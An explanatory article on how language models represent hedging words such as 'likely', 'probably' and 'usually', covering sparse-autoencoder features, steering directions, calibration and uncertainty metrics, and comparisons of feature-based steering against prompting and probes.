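# Hedging words such as "likely" and "probably" inside language models: features, directions and expressed confidence

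## What hedging words do and what an internal feature is

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Someone who says the ferry "probably" leaves at noon has allowed for the chance that it leaves at one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned hedges from human text and use them in their answers. Researchers studying the inside of these models have found features, roughly patterns of activity, that respond to single hedges such as "likely". They have also found a direction of activity that they can turn up or down to make answers express more or less doubt. Neither finding shows how sure a model is of the answer it gives. A model may write "probably" because the text so far reads like a weather forecast, and it may give an answer without a hedge that it would contradict if someone asked the same question again.

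### Kinds of hedge

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, describes hedges as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" and "possibly". Hedges also include auxiliary verbs such as "might" and whole clauses such as "I'm not an expert, but". The hedges most relevant to this subject fall into four groups.

| Kind | Typical words | Example | What stays open |
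|---|---|---|---|
| Probability word | likely, probably, perhaps, unlikely | The ferry will probably leave at noon. | Whether it happens |
| Expectation phrase | is expected to, is projected to | The ferry is expected to leave at noon. | Whether the forecast comes true |
| Adverb of future time | soon, eventually | The ferry will leave soon. | When it happens |
| Frequency adverb | usually, often, sometimes | The ferry usually leaves at noon. | In which cases it happens |

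Probability words come closest to naming a number. They fall in a rough order, with "certainly" near the top, "likely" and "probably" in the middle, and "perhaps" and "possibly" lower down. Intelligence analysts call them words of estimative probability. Writers use expectation phrases to report that somebody expects an event, usually without naming who. If a newspaper prints the second example and the ferry stays in port, the statement is still true as long as somebody expected the ferry to leave.

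"Usually" and "soon" are less obviously hedges. "The ferry usually leaves at noon" is a claim about many days, so one late departure doesn't make it false, as it would if the sentence said "always". When a reader applies the sentence to a single day, "usually" means something like "probably". Someone with no other information about today's ferry will think it has a good chance of leaving at noon. "The ferry will leave soon" doesn't give a time, so the ferry still being in port at a particular hour doesn't prove the speaker wrong.

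"Usually" and "soon" don't always express doubt, though. A harbour master with ten years of logs can be completely certain that the ferry usually leaves at noon. A speaker can say "soon" while knowing the exact time, and in "come back soon" the word modifies a request, so there is no claim to weaken. Probability words and expectation phrases don't always express doubt either. "Passengers are expected to queue" states a rule, and "you should probably sit down" is often just polite. An internal pattern that responds to "usually" may therefore track talk of habits and timetables rather than doubt. To find out, a researcher has to look at the contexts in which the pattern is active and at how changing it affects the model's output.

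### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often word pieces of three or four characters, though common words tend to have their own token. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and an exponential formula converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the logit for "probably" is two points higher than the logit for "certainly", "probably" is about seven times as likely to come next. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

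Most current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

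Attention mainly moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms it at each position. The model computes the logits from the final layer's vector. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can treat this vector as a sum of contributions and examine which of them raised the logit of "probably". The researcher can also add their own vector to the stream.

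The individual numbers in these vectors are rarely meaningful on their own, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the projection of the current vector onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They hold that a feature's activity should predict the concept and that changing this activity should change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adds that a feature can behave linearly, with its strength represented by vector length and features combined by addition, and still occupy more than one dimension. A model could therefore in principle represent a scale from "unlikely"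 to "certain" as one line, a curved path, or a set of separate directions, one per word.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$, with the function ReLU setting negative values to zero:

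$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

The list of strengths is the sparse code, so named because nearly all of them are zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions $W^{dec}_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the following loss small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_i \rVert$$

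The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, of which about 65 per cent never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Because up to 35 per cent of the variance is left out, a researcher who finds no feature for some hedge in a dictionary cannot conclude that the model has none.

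An SAE's features come without names, so researchers or another language model label each one after reading the passages on which it is most active. In its notes, Anthropic distinguishes two tests of a label. Specificity is the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present. A feature labeled "probably" could have high specificity but low sensitivity if, for instance, it fired only in forecasts and another feature covered everyday speech. Anthropic found some evidence that several features jointly cover a broad topic, which is a reason to be careful with phrases like "the hedging feature".

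Researchers who already know which property they want to find can use a difference-in-means direction. They collect two contrasting groups of examples, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, comparing questions that a model answered doubtfully with questions it answered without hedging. They used the activations at the last token of each question and scaled the resulting direction to length one. The method takes little compute, but it returns a direction for any two groups, even ones that differ in unintended ways. If the doubtful answers also concern obscure people, the direction will reflect some obscurity as well as doubt.

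Steering puts a direction to the test. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction $r$ to the activations,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

and watches how the output changes as $\alpha$ grows or turns negative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as one of the most direct ways to learn whether a feature causes a behaviour or merely goes along with it. A positive result still has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which switches refusals on and off need not be the only place where a model represents refusal, or the whole of it, and the same caution applies to hedging. A direction might also produce more "probably" simply by raising the logit of that token, with no effect on anything one would want to call uncertainty.

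Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could run a model on "The polls are close, so she will" and on "The polls are lopsided, so she will", copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first, and see whether "certainly" becomes more likely relative to "probably". Researchers measure the effect as the change in a number computed from the output, often the difference between two logits. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average. If the hedges vanish, the component was necessary for them. To show that it is sufficient, the researcher has to replace everything outside the component and check that the hedges remain. A null result from ablation is weak evidence that the component is uninvolved, because many behaviours have redundant pathways, so other components can compensate for the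 missing one.

### Four things that "confidence" can mean

Ji and colleagues illustrate expressed doubt with the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" Suppose that a model half knows the answer. Over ten attempts it says Bournemouth six times, Middlesbrough three times and Swindon once. (The counts are invented for the example.)

The spread of next-token probabilities is the most readily available number, but it is easy to misread. At the start of an answer, the model may split its probability among "Bournemouth", "The" and "It", because all three are natural ways to start a sentence that names Bournemouth. Much of that spread comes from the choice of wording. Later in the answer, after "The 29th largest city in England", the model will put nearly all its probability on "is", however unsure it is about the city.

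Internal confidence concerns the answer itself. Researchers read it from the activations or estimate it by asking repeatedly. In the example, six of ten samples agree on Bournemouth, so the model's confidence in Bournemouth is 0.6. Semantic entropy summarises the whole set of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers, put two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, and compute the entropy over the clusters:

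$$SE = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

Their main version calculates $P(c)$ by adding up the probabilities of the sampled sentences in a cluster and rescaling so that the clusters sum to one. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each cluster. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if all ten differed. The clustering can make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, it separated answers that gave a full date from an answer that gave only the year, which raised the entropy even though there was hardly any uncertainty. Entropy also misses errors that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten answers, the entropy is zero.

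Stated confidence is the number or category a model gives when asked how sure it is. In this example, the model might reply "90 per cent". That reply is generated text, and it need not match the 0.6 from repeated sampling.

Expressed uncertainty is the doubt a reader takes from the wording. Ji and colleagues call it verbal uncertainty and define it as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer in context. "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" name the same city, but the second scores higher. In practice, another language model usually estimates the listener's probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which averages human ratings, acknowledges that human listeners disagree a good deal, so a single score for "maybe" hides a range of readings.

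### Measuring confidence against truth and against the model

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 60 per cent of the answers given with 60 per cent confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

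Take ten answers. The model states 90 per cent for four of them, of which three are correct, and 60 per cent for the other six, of which three are correct. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.50, so

$$ECE = \tfrac{4}{10}\,|0.75 - 0.90| + \tfrac{6}{10}\,|0.50 - 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12$$

The stated confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the same ten answers it is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by saying 50 per cent every time.

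AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation scores 1 and chance scores 0.5; the ten answers above score 0.625. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, predicted errors clearly better than ordinary entropy over token sequences, with an average AUROC of 0.790 versus 0.691 across 30 combinations of model and task.

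Good calibration does not guarantee a good AUROC. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the errors. They also simulated a less extreme model with near-perfect calibration, an error rate of 25 per cent and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding its least confident answers also meant withholding 52 per cent of the correct ones.

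Faithful expression means that an answer's wording matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a score for this. For each claim in an answer, they take the absolute difference between the probability a reader would assign from the wording alone and the model's internal confidence. The score is one minus the average difference. With an internal confidence of 0.6, a bare "Bournemouth" scores 0.65 if readers take it as 95 per cent certain, and "probably Bournemouth" scores 0.95 if they take it as 65 per cent certain.

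The two standards can therefore conflict. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time without hedging is faithful to its internal confidence but misleads readers. If a model adds "probably" to every answer, its wording may match its overall accuracy but understate its confidence in answers on which its samples all agree. Raw faithfulness scores are also too generous to a model that is nearly always confident and never hedges. To correct for this, researchers average the score within bands of internal confidence and then across the bands, so that a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores about 0.5.

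Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use the definition to build training data. They sample a model's answers, estimate its confidence in each claim, and add the hedge that a fixed table assigns to that level of confidence. The lowest level, 0.1 or below, is labelled "impossible". The resulting examples are faithful by construction, and building them doesn't require checking whether the answers are correct.

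## Features for "likely", "probably" and "perhaps"

Research groups have trained SAEs on many open models (those whose weights anyone can download). The public website Neuronpedia hosts pages for the features in these SAEs, and a number of those features respond to hedges. Each page shows example texts, an automatic label, how often the feature fires, and two lists of tokens. The page covers both the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on the next word, which don't always match.

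### Reading a feature page

One example is feature 557 in a dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 24 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers numbered from zero.

The example texts are passages on which the feature is most active. Neuronpedia finds them by running sample text through the model and the SAE and recording the feature's activation at every token. For this feature, the sample was 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from the Pile, a public text collection. The density is the share of those tokens on which the feature fires. Here it is 0.015 per cent, or roughly 470 tokens, about what one would expect of a feature for a single word or phrase.

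Language models write the feature labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled feature 557 "phrases indicating probability or likelihood of events or conditions", while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "likely to". The first label covers phrases about probability in general and the second only one phrase, so which model writes the label affects what a visitor will think the feature is for.

The token lists need no text at all. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, describe the calculation behind them. One multiplies the feature's decoder direction $W^{dec}_i$ by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. If $u_t$ is the row of that matrix for token $t$ and $f_i$ is the feature's activation, the direct effect on the token's logit is

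$$\Delta\,\text{logit}(t) \approx f_i \,(u_t \cdot W^{dec}_i)$$

Neuronpedia lists the tokens for which the product in brackets is highest and lowest. For feature 557, the highest is " likely" (the leading space is part of the token), at 1.05 per unit of activation. The German " dürfte", as in "das dürfte stimmen" ("that is probably right"), is at 0.54.

Suppose, for illustration, that the feature fires with a strength of 2. The logit of " likely" rises by 2.10 and that of " dürfte" by 1.08. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 2.10 multiplies the odds of " likely" by about 8.2, which would raise its probability from 2 per cent to about 14 per cent. At a strength of 4, the odds rise by a factor of 67 and the probability reaches about 58 per cent. Because the odds grow exponentially with the feature's strength, a weak activation has much less than a proportional effect. In an English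 sentence, " dürfte" remains very improbable at either strength because its initial probability is tiny, and a strength of 2 only roughly triples it.

This arithmetic leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the whole vector before the model computes its logits. It also leaves out the 17 layers between layer 24 and the output, any of which might use the feature and strengthen or cancel its effect. Bloom and Lin warn that a feature's direct contribution to the logits is only part of what it does.

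The lists are also noisy. Three programming names, "tagHelperRunner", "SuccessListener" and "WriteTagHelper", score higher than " dürfte" on the same page. The German word's meaning makes a coincidence hard to believe, but its score alone would not distinguish it from the irrelevant tokens. The tokens that the feature lowers most include "iomanip" (part of the C++ programming language), " Company" and " Cow". Looking for an opposite of "likely" there would be a mistake, because Bloom and Lin found that the bottom of the list often has no interpretation even when the top has a clear one.

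### Hedging words in different dictionaries

The table compares feature 557 with seven others. For a word that appears in several spellings, the table gives the largest effect. Effect sizes are comparable only within a row, because each dictionary has its own activation scale.

| Model and layer | Main effects on related tokens, per unit of activation | Density |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | perhaps +3.06, maybe +2.42, possibly +2.00, doubtless +1.86, presumably +1.56, probably +1.55 | 0.011% |
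| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | likely +1.45, unlikely +0.96, likelihood +0.91 | 0.100% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version), layer 9 | likely +1.66, likelihood +1.05, unlikely +0.96 | 0.014% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version), layer 20 | probably +1.17, likely +0.92, wahrscheinlich +0.82 | 0.010% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 24 | likely +1.05, likelihood +0.56, dürfte +0.54 | 0.015% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | none among the most affected tokens | 0.011% |
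| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17 | "LIK" −0.07 | 0.000% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 25 (transcoder) | likely −0.90, chances −0.61, probable −0.56 | 10.3% |

The GPT-2 feature is the simplest to interpret. Joseph Bloom trained its dictionary on the residual stream before the first layer, where the vector at each position holds only the token's embedding (its entry in the model's table of word vectors) and its position. The feature can therefore respond to which word is present but not to the rest of the sentence. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. A direction close to the embedding of "perhaps" will therefore raise the logit of "perhaps", so Neuronpedia's list for this feature is in effect a list of words with similar embeddings. It includes "doubtless", which expresses near certainty, alongside "perhaps" and "maybe", which commit the speaker to very little.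 These words share a function, which is to show how far the speaker backs a claim.

A feature for high probability should promote "likely" and suppress "unlikely". According to Neuronpedia, the layer 10 feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes both words, as does the layer 9 feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Shared spelling could explain some of this, since the layer 10 list also includes the fragment "LIK", but it can't explain why the list includes " Probable". These features probably represent the vocabulary of likelihood without specifying the degree of probability. Other features in the same models might still represent the degree.

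In deeper layers, the top tokens seem slightly more related in meaning. The layer 20 feature raises "probably", "likely", the slang spelling "prolly" and German "wahrscheinlich", and Neuronpedia shows no unrelated programming tokens in its top ten. "Unlikely" is missing from the top ten at both layer 20 and layer 24. Ten tokens are too few to tell whether later features are more specific about degree or these two dictionaries just divided up the vocabulary differently.

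The Llama features differ from the others. They come from Llama Scope, a set of SAEs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini labelled one of them "the word 'likely' in various contexts", yet the tokens that Neuronpedia lists as most raised by it are fragments such as "ousel" and "ognito", at 0.07. The other is labelled "instances of the word 'likely'", but the only related token in Neuronpedia's lists is "LIK", which the feature lowers very slightly. The small numbers could just reflect a different scale. But scale doesn't affect the order of the tokens, and "likely" should be near the top if either feature directly promoted it.

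### Detecting, promoting and suppressing a word

A feature can detect a word, promote it or suppress it. A detecting feature fires when the word appears in the text the model is reading, whoever wrote it. A promoting feature makes the model more likely to write the word next, and a suppressing feature makes it less likely.

Features that detect "likely" are easy to confuse with features that promote it, since "likely" can appear many times on the page for either kind. The position of the activation helps to tell them apart. In "the ferry is likely to leave", a feature that detects "likely" fires on that word, where the next word should be "to". A feature that usefully promotes "likely" has to fire one token earlier, on "is". If a feature fires on "likely" and also has "likely" at the top of its list of promoted tokens, a literal reading of the list implies that the feature would make the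 model write "likely likely". In many such cases, "likely" is probably on the list only because the vector contains a trace of the current word.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this distinction into two scores. Their input score starts from the texts that excite a feature most. It is the fraction of the peak tokens in those texts that also appear among the 20 tokens whose logits the feature raises most. For the output score they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with and without a strong push along the feature. Each time they take the best-placed of the 20 tokens and weight its probability $p$ by its rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

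$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{pushed}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the typical feature in the first half of the layers had a high input score and an output score near zero. In the last third, the typical feature had a high output score and an input score near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

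Arad and colleagues steered with a detecting feature in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. When they amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 feature for "hair", which has an output score of 0.81, produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. By analogy, someone who amplifies an early feature for "likely" to get more cautious answers may get a stray "to" instead. The layer 20 and layer 24 features in the table sit about 50 and 60 per cent of the way through Gemma 2 9B, where Arad and colleagues found few strong promoters, so a score of 1.05 for "likely" does not guarantee that steering with the feature will work.

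The Llama features, if their labels are right, detect "likely" without directly promoting it. Such a feature would get an input score near zero, because that score depends on the feature's own logit list as well as on what activates it. The Llama features may differ from Gemma's because Gemma 2, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, whereas Llama 3.1 8B uses separate ones. In Llama, a direction that marks "likely" in the input therefore need not align with the direction that promotes "likely" in the output. The features could still influence hedging through later layers.

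Suppression is the rarest of the three in these examples. The layer 25 feature in Gemma 2 2B comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using few features at a time. Layer 25 is the model's last, so only the final normalisation comes between the feature and the logits. Neuronpedia's figures imply that an activation of 2 would lower the logit of " likely" by 1.80, which cuts its odds to about a sixth. But the feature fires on one token in ten, far too often for it to concern only "likely". Gemini 2.0 Flash described it as "words indicating opinions or likelihoods" under one labelling method and as "Foreign / unusual characters" under another. The second label fits the Japanese and German headings that the feature promotes. If the first label is right about the strongest activations, the feature might help to stop the model from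 repeating "likely" straight after writing it. This is a guess, and testing it would require ablating the feature.

Bloom and Lin had already described suppression features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They identified them by plotting each feature's effects on all tokens and looking for a long tail on the negative side. They weren't sure that suppression features formed a separate class, since many looked like specialised versions of features that sort tokens by capital letters and leading spaces.

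### How reliable the labels are

Labels are the least trustworthy part of a feature's page, because a language model writes them from a handful of examples. In one method on Neuronpedia, the labelling model receives 24 tokens around each activation peak, the peak token, and the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most. Many of the resulting labels are short and plausible, such as "browser developer tools", but one is hundreds of words of the model's deliberation about what to write, which went into the label field by mistake. Using a similar method, one model labelled a layer 0 feature in Gemma 2 2B "con", and another labelled it "science/tech". Neuronpedia lists both labels with the same snippet about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Either label fits that snippet, but they lead to completely different predictions about the next text.

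Labels for a hedging feature can even contradict each other. For a feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows the label "adverbs of certainty" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "phrases expressing conjecture or uncertainty" from GPT-4o mini. Words like "surely" might justify both, since people often say "surely" when they aren't sure. The tokens whose logits the feature raises do little to show which label is better, since they include " underestimate", " ought" and " regret" but no hedges.

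The problem persists in newer models. In Gemma 3 27B, a later Google model, one feature has the label "hesitation and uncertainty". It raises "idk" (short for "I don't know") and an Arabic word for "pardon", but also the Korean word for "several", all by less than 0.5. The feature's Neuronpedia page gives no score for how well the label predicts its activity on new text. Such scores can also be hard to interpret. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* describes an experiment in which automatic labels scored close to chance, and its author couldn't tell whether the labels or the scoring method was at fault.

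A label written from a feature's strongest activations also leaves out the weak ones, which are often harder to interpret. A feature can also fail to fire where its label implies it should. Training an SAE for sparsity favors using one feature instead of two, so a specific feature such as "likely to" can fire in place of a general feature for likelihood. Researchers call this feature absorption, and when it happens, counting how often the general feature fires would undercount the hedges.

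The dictionary is partly a matter of choice. Those in the table range from 16,384 to 131,072 features, and a bigger dictionary has room for separate "likely" and "probably" features where a smaller one might have a single feature for both. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A claim that a model has a feature for "perhaps" is therefore about the model and one dictionary, and it would be stronger if the feature appeared in several dictionaries.

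### SAE features against simpler methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. The researchers took 500 concepts for each dictionary from Neuronpedia's labels, so every concept came with an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. GPT-4o mini wrote responses containing each concept. Each concept had 144 labelled examples for training and about 72 for the detection test, which included hard cases where a related word appeared in a different sense. The models were the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each.

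They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For example, "perhaps perhaps perhaps" contains the concept but gets an overall score of zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
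|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction from labelled activations. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction jointly for detection and steering.

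The two SAE rows are the most informative for hedging features. When Wu and colleagues chose features by their labels, detection was poor, with an AUROC of 0.695. When they instead chose whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, AUROC rose to 0.917. The labels therefore caused much of the detection problem, and the dictionary often did contain a usable detector. Steering didn't improve, which agrees with the separation that Arad and colleagues later found between detecting and promoting. A classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the best methods, so a high detection score doesn't require a direction that captures anything beyond vocabulary.

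Stanford NLP's example pages show the same problem. They belong to a viewer that the researchers released with dictionaries trained on labelled examples, so the features in them are not necessarily SAE features. On the page for "expressions of uncertainty or conjecture", eight of the nine top texts are full of phrases such as "one could speculate", but the fourth is a request for Python code that extracts the comments from a web page. Further down, an arithmetic problem about necklaces ranks above an answer saying that "perhaps" the New York Giants "might have claimed victory" in the 1988 Super Bowl. A neighbouring concept, "phrases indicating uncertainty or ambiguity", does much better. In the sample on its page, every text in the upper part of the range is hedged, and the lower part consists of plain answers, arithmetic and code.

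A feature that fires on hedging words does not show that the model is uncertain, even if it detects those words perfectly. One of the texts reads "It seems that Venus might actually be the hottest planet", although there is no doubt that it is. The hedging is almost certainly there because GPT-4o mini was instructed to write in that style, and the activation comes from Gemma processing the result. The activation shows that Gemma detected the wording, but not whether Gemma could correctly name the hottest planet. The same holds when a model processes its own output, because a detector fires on "probably" whatever the reason the model wrote it. Researchers who want features for the model's own uncertainty have to select them by some other measure, such as the entropy of its output.

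Later work has improved SAE steering a good deal but has not changed the ranking. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and reported two to three times the AxBench result, reaching 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.470 at layer 31. The filter accounts for only part of that gain, because their own rerun without it scored 0.293 and 0.387, well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues got. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the scores of the competing methods cover all concepts. Filtering by output score is still useful in practice, since the score takes a single run of the model and picks out features that steer better.

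Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts by topic, and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. With these labels, SAE steering on several of the sites came close to LoRA, a light form of finetuning that had scored about 0.6 when Wu and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 9B, but prompting still did better. They were surprised that dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, because it means that features chosen only for what they detect can sometimes steer quite well. This doesn't fit easily with the sharp division in Arad and colleagues' results. However, the tags name topics such as baseball, and a feature for a topic may be different in kind from a feature for one adverb.

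Researchers have not settled on how to choose features for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores on all three models they tried, most on the smallest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, when steering with several features at once, some random subsets of the leading candidates worked better than the usual choice of the features with the highest statistical scores. HyperSteer, in which a second network generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, is the only method above prompting on the leaderboard of Stanford NLP's *AxBench*. It has a score at only one layer of each model, where it beats prompting by 0.742 to 0.731 on the smaller and 1.091 to 1.075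 on the larger.

All of these scores are averages over hundreds of concepts, few of which relate to hedging. They also depend on whether the concept appears in the text. A steered answer that hedges about which planet is hottest would get the top score for "expressions of uncertainty", whether or not the model was uncertain that the answer is Venus.

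## Features for expectation, future time and frequency

SAE dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama also contain features for hedges such as "is expected to", "soon" and "usually". Most of these features concern events, dates and habits, and few are obviously related to words like "perhaps".

### Expected, planned and hoped-for events

A feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small fires on the verb after "is expected to", "is projected to" and "is set to". Neuronpedia lists dozens of texts that activate it, with the token on which it peaks in each. If the feature measured probability, it should fire more strongly on confident forecasts than on tentative ones. A selection, with the peak token in italics:

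| Wording | Activation |
|---|---|
| The device is expected to *hit* the market | 11.18 |
| EU emissions are tentatively projected to *decline* | 10.81 |
| Intel is set to *launch* its entire Kaby Lake desktop lineup | 9.86 |
| SDOT is planning to *implement* the changes | 8.60 |
| is widely expected to *seek* and win another six-year Kremlin term | 7.31 |
| He hopes to *see* the measure approved | 5.79 |
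| are expected to *be* a top priority | 5.59 |
| We plan to *renov*ate an existing building | 4.80 |
| He could conceivably *play* | 2.92 |
| Arena pledged to *revive* a proposal | 2.52 |
| are expected *this* week | 1.18 |

The scores only roughly resemble a scale of probability. "Expected" is at the top, "hopes" in the middle and "could conceivably" near the bottom, but a "tentatively projected" decline scores well above a "widely expected" candidacy. "Expected to" scores 11.18 before "hit" and half as much before "be", although the phrase is equally confident in both. A pledge, which commits the speaker more than a hope does, scores less than half as much as "hopes to see".

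The feature seems to mark the verb of an anticipated event, most strongly in announcements of product launches and growth figures. The anticipation can be in the past, as with a flight that "was scheduled to take-off at 4am", where the feature reaches 8.40. It fires on about one token in 250, many times as often as most of the "likely" features. It raises "tomorrow" and "someday", which could follow a verb like "launch", and lowers "supposed" and "supposedly".

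### Schedules, deadlines, "soon" and "eventually"

The next table compares this feature with seven others that concern the future, with effects again per unit of activation.

| Model and layer | Tokens raised most (selection) | Density |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | tomorrow +0.99, someday +0.80 | 0.391% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | expire +1.02, testify +1.00, arrive +0.99 | 0.122% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 2025 +1.66, 2020 +1.64, 2030 +1.57 | 0.090% |
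| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | prochain +0.99, prossima +0.85, tomorrow +0.75 | 0.506% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 ("soon") | enough +0.99, thereafter +0.95 | 0.061% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 ("expect") | Expect +0.90, expecting +0.86, hoping +0.68 | 0.156% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | soon +0.24, eventual +0.16, eventually +0.15 | 0.075% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 | soon +1.27, shortly +0.65, imminent +0.45 | 0.300% |

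None of the eight has a probability word among its ten most raised tokens.

The three GPT-2 features could cover successive positions in one sentence, such as "The satellite is scheduled to arrive by 2030". The layer 6 feature, which Neuronpedia labels as being about scheduled events, makes verbs more likely as the next token, so it would be useful on "to". The layer 5 feature fires on "arrive". The layer 10 feature, which Neuronpedia labels "phrases that indicate time frames or deadlines", makes years more likely, so it would be useful on "by". The positions for layers 6 and 10 are guesses from the token lists, but the example texts show the layer 5 position directly. If the guesses are right, GPT-2 can write a well-formed forecast using features for verbs and dates, without any estimate of how likely the event is.

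The layer 5 feature in Gemma 2 2B closely resembles the GPT-2 one. According to Neuronpedia, it also raises "tomorrow" and "someday", but the tokens it raises most are French, Italian and Spanish words for "next". Two companies trained these models separately, so a feature for anticipated events is probably not an artifact of one dictionary.

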